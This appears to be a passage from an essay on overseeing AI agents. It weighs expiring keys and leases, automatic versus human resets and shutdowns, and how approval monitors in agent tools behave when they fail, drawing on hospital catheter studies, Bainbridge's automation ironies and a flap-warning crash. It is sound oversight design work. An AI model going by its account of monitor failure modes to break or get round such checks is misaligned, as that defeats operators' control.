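Leases that a person must renew also cause interruptions. If managers forget to renew 5% of the weekly leases for 200 agents, ten agents stop each week. Somebody will soon suggest monthly leases, then yearly ones, or a script that renews every lease automatically. Each change reduces the interruptions, but after a few such changes the leases no longer stop any agents.

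A company can notice this by comparing how long each permission lasts with how long it is needed. If the quarterly refund report takes an hour and its key lasts 90 days, the key is unnecessary for 2,159 of its 2,160 hours. A permanent job such as answering tickets has no end point, so it is more useful to check how long the agent would keep its access after the last person who needed it left.

Warnings a few days before expiry would prevent some of the interruptions without lengthening the lease. A team whose agent expires at an inconvenient time will usually favour an exception, so the company could also set a maximum lease that only someone outside the team can extend, with a written reason.

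### Stopping or continuing when the interlock fails

The designers of an interlock have to decide in advance what happens to the agent if the interlock breaks down. It can fail closed, which stops the agent, or fail open, which lets the agent continue without the limit.

Li, Huang and colleagues tested this choice in Claude Code and Codex CLI, which can use a language model to approve or block an agent's actions. They made the monitoring model fail in five ways, such as returning an empty reply or dropping the connection. Both products blocked the action every time, after one to three minutes of retries. Blocking is the right result for a dangerous command, and it removes an obvious reason for an attacker to break the monitor.

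But stopping is safe only if the work can wait or somebody else can do it. When the Palmdale radio system switched itself off in 2004, controllers lost contact with aircraft in flight. If all 200 of the support company's agents depend on its lease service and are set to stop when it fails, a single fault in that service at 2:00 in the morning will stop all of them.

Agents with short-lived keys can keep working when the service that issues the keys fails briefly. If a key lasts an hour and the agent renews it after 30 minutes, the service can be down for up to 30 minutes without any effect. An outage of more than an hour stops every agent. With longer-lived keys, agents could keep working through longer outages, but a thief would also have more time to use a stolen key.

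The company can make a different choice for each of the agent's tasks. Refunds can usually wait until morning, so the payment key should fail closed. A customer who can't log in may need an answer that night, so the agent could keep replying to tickets with read-only access while an alarm wakes an engineer. The read-only key should have its own end time, which the customer database checks without contacting the broken lease service.

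## Automatic resets compared with resets by people

Few experiments seem to have compared a reminder with automation on the same task, but Silva, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) did so in *Between Alarms and Scheduling*. They asked 152 students in Portugal to send an email at 7 p.m. two days later and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group set a reminder, such as a phone alarm, another scheduled the email to send automatically, and the third had to rely on memory. An email counted as on time if it went out within 15 minutes of 7 p.m.

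| | Memory alone | Reminder | Scheduled email |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Emails sent on time** | 37% | 84% | 92% |
| **Average confidence beforehand, out of 100** | 64.5 | 88.9 | 92.7 |
| **Average number of times students thought about the task** | 5.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Both aids did far better than memory alone. The 8-point difference between them could easily be due to chance (p = 0.205), but that doesn't show they are equally good. The experiment had about 50 people in each group and would have needed about 255 to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

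Four of the 51 scheduled emails did not go out on time, possibly because of a scheduling or system error. None of the four students affected sent theirs by hand in time. They had little reason to check, since people in that group were very confident the email would go out.

The experiment tested both aids under favorable conditions. Everyone in the reminder group set the reminder in the laboratory, but an engineer may never set one. Sending the scheduled email at 7 p.m. never caused a problem, while an automatic restart can interrupt an agent that is processing a refund.

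### Catheters that nobody remembers

Hospitals have a similar problem with urinary catheters, tubes that drain the bladder. A catheter that a patient no longer needs keeps working, much like an old payment key, and the risk of infection grows with time. Cornia, Amory and colleagues, in *Computer-Based Order Entry Decreases Duration of Indwelling Urinary Catheterization in Hospitalized Patients*, say that about one in five catheters is unnecessary. In earlier research they cite, doctors and medical students did not know about a patient's catheter in 28% of cases, and in 41% of cases where the patient had no good reason to have one.

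*Interventions to reduce urinary catheter use* (Meddings, 2013) lists four steps to removing a catheter. A doctor has to notice it, realise that the patient no longer needs it and write an order, and then a nurse has to take it out. A reminder tells staff that the catheter is there. A stop order tells them to remove it when a condition is met, such as 24 to 48 hours having passed since surgery. Some stop orders let nurses remove the catheter without asking a doctor, which can bypass the first three steps.

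A review by Meddings and colleagues, *Systematic review and meta-analysis* (2010), pooled 14 studies of both methods. Infections per day of catheter use fell by 52%, and patients had a catheter for 2.61 fewer days on average. Staff had to put catheters back in about as often as before, so they don't seem to have removed many too early. *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals*, a guide for US hospitals, cites a later estimate of 53% fewer infections. But five of the 11 studies behind that estimate also tried to insert fewer catheters, so we can't attribute the whole reduction to earlier removal.

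The 2010 review doesn't settle whether stop orders or reminders work better. Stop orders shortened catheter use by an average of 0.30 standard deviations, which was statistically significant. The average for reminders was much larger, at 1.54, but too uncertain to be statistically significant (p = 0.071). The two averages also come from different studies in different hospitals.

Randomised trials have found smaller benefits. In one, 692 patients in three Ontario hospitals received either usual care or a prewritten order to remove their urinary catheter unless they met certain criteria. The order shortened catheter use by 1.34 days. About 19% of patients with the order got an infection, compared with 20% of the others, so the trial showed no clear reduction in infections. An editor's note in *Automatic stop orders reduced duration of indwelling urinary catheterisation in hospital* reports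 that infection data were available for fewer than 80% of the patients. Staff had to reinsert the catheter in 8.6% of patients with the order and 7.0% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Mitchell, Northcote and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing urinary catheter use using an electronic reminder system in hospitalized patients*, tested a reminder on 1,167 patients in an Australian hospital. Nurses stuck a tag on the catheter bag that flashed green for 24 hours, then faster in red, to prompt them to reconsider the catheter. Ten wards started using the tags at different times, in random order. Overall, staff removed catheters at almost the same rate with the tags as without (a ratio of 1.02, where 1 means no difference). Outside intensive care, average catheter use fell by 23%, from 5.00 to 3.84 days. This subgroup result comes from a trial that found no overall effect, but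 it's plausible because intensive-care nurses also rated the tag as much less helpful than other nurses did.

Studies of rules that let nurses decide when to remove a catheter report mostly positive results. Su (2024), in *Effectiveness of Nurse-Driven Protocols in Reducing Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, pooled ten studies and found that 35% of patients had a catheter under these rules, compared with 49% without them. But *Using statistical process control charts to measure changes* reports no sign of improvement at a large academic health system that introduced such a rule. Interviews in *Exploring Barriers and Facilitators*, a study of intensive-care units in Saudi Arabia, suggest one reason a rule might fail. Nurses who had permission to remove catheters still waited for a doctor's approval, to avoid conflict.

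Even an "automatic" stop order in a hospital usually needs someone to carry it out, so the catheter studies don't test a mechanism that needs nobody. They are decent evidence for reducing the number of steps that depend on people. Many followed patients for less than six months, though, and the effect may fade as staff get used to the prompt. Meddings also notes that large hospitals often delegate tasks such as data collection without making anyone responsible for the overall problem. The software company could make the same mistake by assigning someone to report on old keys but no one to revoke them.

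### Bainbridge's argument against relying on automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) makes the best-known case against leaving such jobs to machines. It is mainly about industrial plants, where computers had taken over routine control and people were left to watch them and step in when something went wrong.

Skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An operator who once controlled a plant by hand may be out of practice after months of watching a computer do it. The operator then has to take over when the plant is behaving abnormally, which requires more skill than usual. People also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

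Watching the computer is also hard. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. An alarm can alert them to problems, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

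If the software company automated all its restarts, it could end up in the same position. After two years, perhaps no engineer would remember how to stop the support agent by hand, and nobody would think to check whether the restarts were still happening.

Researchers call this loss of vigilance automation complacency, in which people check a system less carefully once it has proved reliable. Dismukes describes a related effect in a flight simulator, where pilots looked out of the window much more often when other aircraft appeared on a possible collision course. Within minutes of the last one, they were looking out little more than they had before any appeared. This is only indirect evidence, because the pilots were watching for rare events rather than supervising a machine. Students who trusted a reminder likewise did badly when it failed to appear.

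People don't always leave the work to the machine. Bainbridge quotes a study in which operators let a computer do most of the work when they weren't busy but often overrode it when they were. In another study, operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well.

### When the flap warning failed

In two US airline accidents between 1987 and 2001, crews forgot to set the wing flaps for take-off. One was Delta Flight 1141, a Boeing 727 taking off from Dallas-Fort Worth on 31 August 1988. Large aircraft need their flaps extended to climb at take-off speed, and an alarm should sound if a crew opens the throttles before setting the flaps.

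The aircraft was in a long queue, and the crew had shut down one engine to save fuel. They restarted it when they were fourth in line and began their checklists. The controller then unexpectedly told them to pass the other aircraft, and cleared them for take-off 30 seconds later. When the flight engineer read out the item for the flaps and slats (the movable panels on the front of the wing), the first officer quickly gave the standard answer, "Fifteen, fifteen, green light", but the crew had set neither. A mechanical fault kept the alarm from sounding. The aircraft began to climb, stalled and crashed beyond the runway, killing 12 passengers and two crew members.

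A working alarm is also silent when the flaps are in the right position, so the crew couldn't tell from the silence whether it worked. They were in a hurry and had given the correct answer on thousands of earlier flights, and Dismukes's account doesn't suggest that trusting the alarm made them careless. The accident is better evidence that an alarm can fail unnoticed than that alarms make people complacent.

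It is also weak evidence about whether alarms are worthwhile. On other flights the alarm has worked, and the crew has left the runway to set the flaps.

### Replies to Bainbridge

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. Processes that somebody has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight, are more difficult. Resetting an AI agent is usually closer to the easy case, since an agent that stops issuing refunds for an hour is a nuisance but not a physical danger. The radio failure of 2004 shows that some systems are harder to stop.

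The reminder experiment suggested that complacency is also a weak reason to avoid a reliable alarm. An engineer who forgets 5% of restarts would miss only 1% by relying completely on an alarm that fails 1% of the time, if someone repaired the alarm after each failure. The company would therefore probably gain more from testing its alarms than from telling engineers to be vigilant.

Bainbridge recommends "alarms on alarms" for rare events that people must notice quickly, and argues that automatic systems should fail obviously. By that standard, giving a key an expiry date is better than scheduling a program to revoke it. Nobody notices if the program doesn't run, but people soon complain if the key expires while the agent still needs it.

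Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by controlling the plant by hand for a short period each shift or by practising on a simulator. The company could automate most restarts and have an engineer do one by hand every quarter.

An interlock doesn't help with an agent that never goes through it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later reassessment of Bainbridge's argument, found that cheap cloud computing can make systems less dependable when developers bypass company procedures. The sales team that built its invoice agent in an afternoon could easily give it a permanent key. To prevent that, the customer database would have to reject any key without an end date, no matter who created it.

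### The cost of one reset

The company can compare the two methods by estimating what each costs per reset, including the harm when a reset goes wrong. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* proposes a similar calculation for deciding whether a person or a machine should detect faults, based on how likely misses and false alarms are and how much harm each would do.

For a person, the expected cost of one reset is

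*h* + *pM*,

and for an interlock it is

*uU* + *fqM*.

The values in the table are illustrative, and a company would have to replace them with its own.

| Symbol | Meaning | Illustrative value |
|---|---|---|
| ***h*** | Labour for one reset | $20 |
| ***p*** | Chance that the person misses the reset | 0.05 |
| ***M*** | Harm from a missed reset | $10,000 |
| ***u*** | Chance that the interlock acts at a bad time | 0.1 |
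| ***U*** | Harm when it does | $1,000 |
| ***f*** | Chance that the interlock fails silently | 0.01 |
| ***q*** | Chance that nobody notices the failure in time | 0.85 |

The value of *q* matches the students who were certain of a reminder and remembered only 15% of the time without it. With these numbers, the person costs

20 + 0.05 × 10,000 = $520

per reset, and the interlock costs

0.1 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 0.85 × 10,000 = 100 + 85 = $185.

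Now suppose that a badly timed reset does $6,000 of harm. The interlock then costs 600 + 85 = $685, and the person is cheaper. Rearranging the two formulas shows where the balance lies. The person is cheaper when

*uU* > *h* + (*p* − *fq*)*M*,

which here means when bad timing costs more than $435 per reset on average. At *u* = 0.1, that happens once *U* exceeds $4,350.

The person's reliability matters just as much. If *U* is $1,000, relying on a person who misses fewer than 1.65% of resets, or about one in 60, costs less than the interlock. For an agent without an owner, *p* is 1 and nobody spends any time on the reset, so leaving it to people costs the full $10,000, far more than even a $685 interlock.

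The formula probably understates the interlock's cost because it uses the same *M* for a silent failure as for a single lapse. An engineer who forgets this week will probably remember next week, while a broken scheduler may miss every reset until someone repairs it. If the harm adds up, a silent failure that causes five missed resets raises the interlock's cost to 100 + 5 × 85 = $525, slightly more than the person's. A daily check that the resets are happening would reduce both *q* and the length of the failure.

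In another respect the formula favours the person, because it assumes that people never reset an agent at a bad time, and an engineer in a hurry might. It also leaves out the cost of building the interlock, which matters for one agent but much less when the company spreads it over 200.

### Credentials, context and shutdown

The best method depends on the kind of reset, mainly because *M* and *U* vary between kinds. The next table uses different illustrative values for *M* and *U* and keeps the other values the same.

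| Reset | *M* | *U* | Cost with a person | Cost with an interlock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Revoking the temporary key for the refund report** | $10,000 | $200 | $520 | $105 |
| **Clearing the support agent's context** | $500 | $100 | $45 | $14 |
| **Shutting the support agent down fully** | $10,000 | $6,000 | $520 | $685 |

Automatic expiry suits the temporary key well. If the key expires too soon, an engineer spends a few minutes creating another, whereas a forgotten key could let a thief into the accounts. The support agent's payment key is a harder case, because if it expires, customers wait for refunds until somebody replaces it.

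Automating context clearing costs little, and so do mistakes, as long as the agent has saved its notes. Even an engineer who never forgot would cost $20 each time, more than the interlock. Paying a person might still be worthwhile if they noticed other problems while looking at the agent, but the formula doesn't include that benefit. If the agent has to keep a long and delicate job in its context, *U* could be much higher than $100.

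An engineer's judgement is most valuable in a full shutdown. The engineer can see that the agent is halfway through moving customer records and wait an hour. But the company may be able to give the interlock some of the same information. If the agent stopped taking on new work before the shutdown and finished its open tasks, *u* might fall from 0.1 to 0.02. The interlock would then cost 120 + 85 = $205, less than half as much as the person. The company should therefore check how much of the disruption from automatic shutdowns it could avoid before it decides to leave shutdowns to people.

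### Expiry that a person has to renew

The company can also combine the two methods by using leases that a manager has to renew. If the manager forgets, the agent stops instead of continuing to run. Under the first set of illustrative values, a 5% chance of forgetting has an expected cost of 0.05 × $1,000 = $50 per renewal, compared with 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 for a reset by hand. Even if stopping the agent does $6,000 of harm, the expected cost is only $300 per renewal.

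Cornia and colleagues ran the hospital trial closest to this design. At a US veterans' hospital, catheter orders that doctors entered on the computer had a default stop date 72 hours later. The computer then prompted the doctor to renew or discontinue the order. Patients on the ward with this system had a catheter for 5 days on average, compared with 8 days on the other ward. The two wards swapped roles after eight weeks, so the difference is unlikely to come from the wards themselves. But only 70 patients had catheters, too few to show any effect on infections.

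Cornia and colleagues found that many of the computer's alerts went unanswered because doctors did not know the system well. When an alert went unanswered, the catheter stayed in the patient, since only the order had an end date. A leased payment key, by contrast, stops working if no one responds, because the key itself expires. AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare quality, lists a catheter order with a timed default stop date among its example strategies, but a nurse still has to take the catheter out.

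The main weakness of the combined design is that managers may approve every request without thinking. Suppose one lease in 20 belongs to an agent that nobody needs any more. If the manager renews them all, the expected harm is 0.05 × $10,000 = $500 per renewal, as much as with an engineer who forgets 5% of resets. The company would also pay for the manager's time.

Managers are likely to approve requests without checking them, because approval is nearly always correct. A manager with 200 agents on weekly leases would get 200 requests a week and should approve about 190 of them. The first officer of Flight 1141 answered the checklist in similar conditions, after thousands of flights on which the flaps had been set.

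Longer leases would mean fewer requests. At $20 per renewal, 200 agents cost $4,000 a week to renew weekly, but about $308 a week to renew every 13 weeks. However, access would outlast its purpose by an average of six and a half weeks, compared with three and a half days for weekly renewals. This may be acceptable for an agent that can only read public web pages, but probably not for one that can pay refunds.

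The company could save the manager's attention for cases that need a decision. The support agent's context can be cleared automatically every night, and the temporary key for the refund report should expire when the job ends. A person has to judge whether the agent still needs permanent access, such as the payment key.

The form can also make the manager check the agent's use before approving a renewal. Cornia and colleagues' computer order required doctors to choose a reason for the catheter. On the wards that used it, 92% of catheters had an order on record, compared with 29% elsewhere, though a recorded reason doesn't prove that anyone thought about it. A renewal form could show how many refunds the agent has paid since the last renewal and include a field for who still needs it. A manager who sees that the agent has paid no refunds, or who can't name anyone who needs it, has a reason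 to let the key expire.

To find out whether managers read the requests, the company could occasionally include one for a test agent that clearly should not be renewed. Bainbridge warns against making a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators will stop trusting it. A test request avoids this problem because the lease system keeps working properly. If most managers approve the test agent, the company will know that its renewals offer little protection.

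If a key expires because the manager who renewed it has left, the engineer who has to fix the problem will want to renew it immediately. The system should first require the name of a new owner who has agreed to take over renewing it, or the same thing will happen when the next lease runs out.
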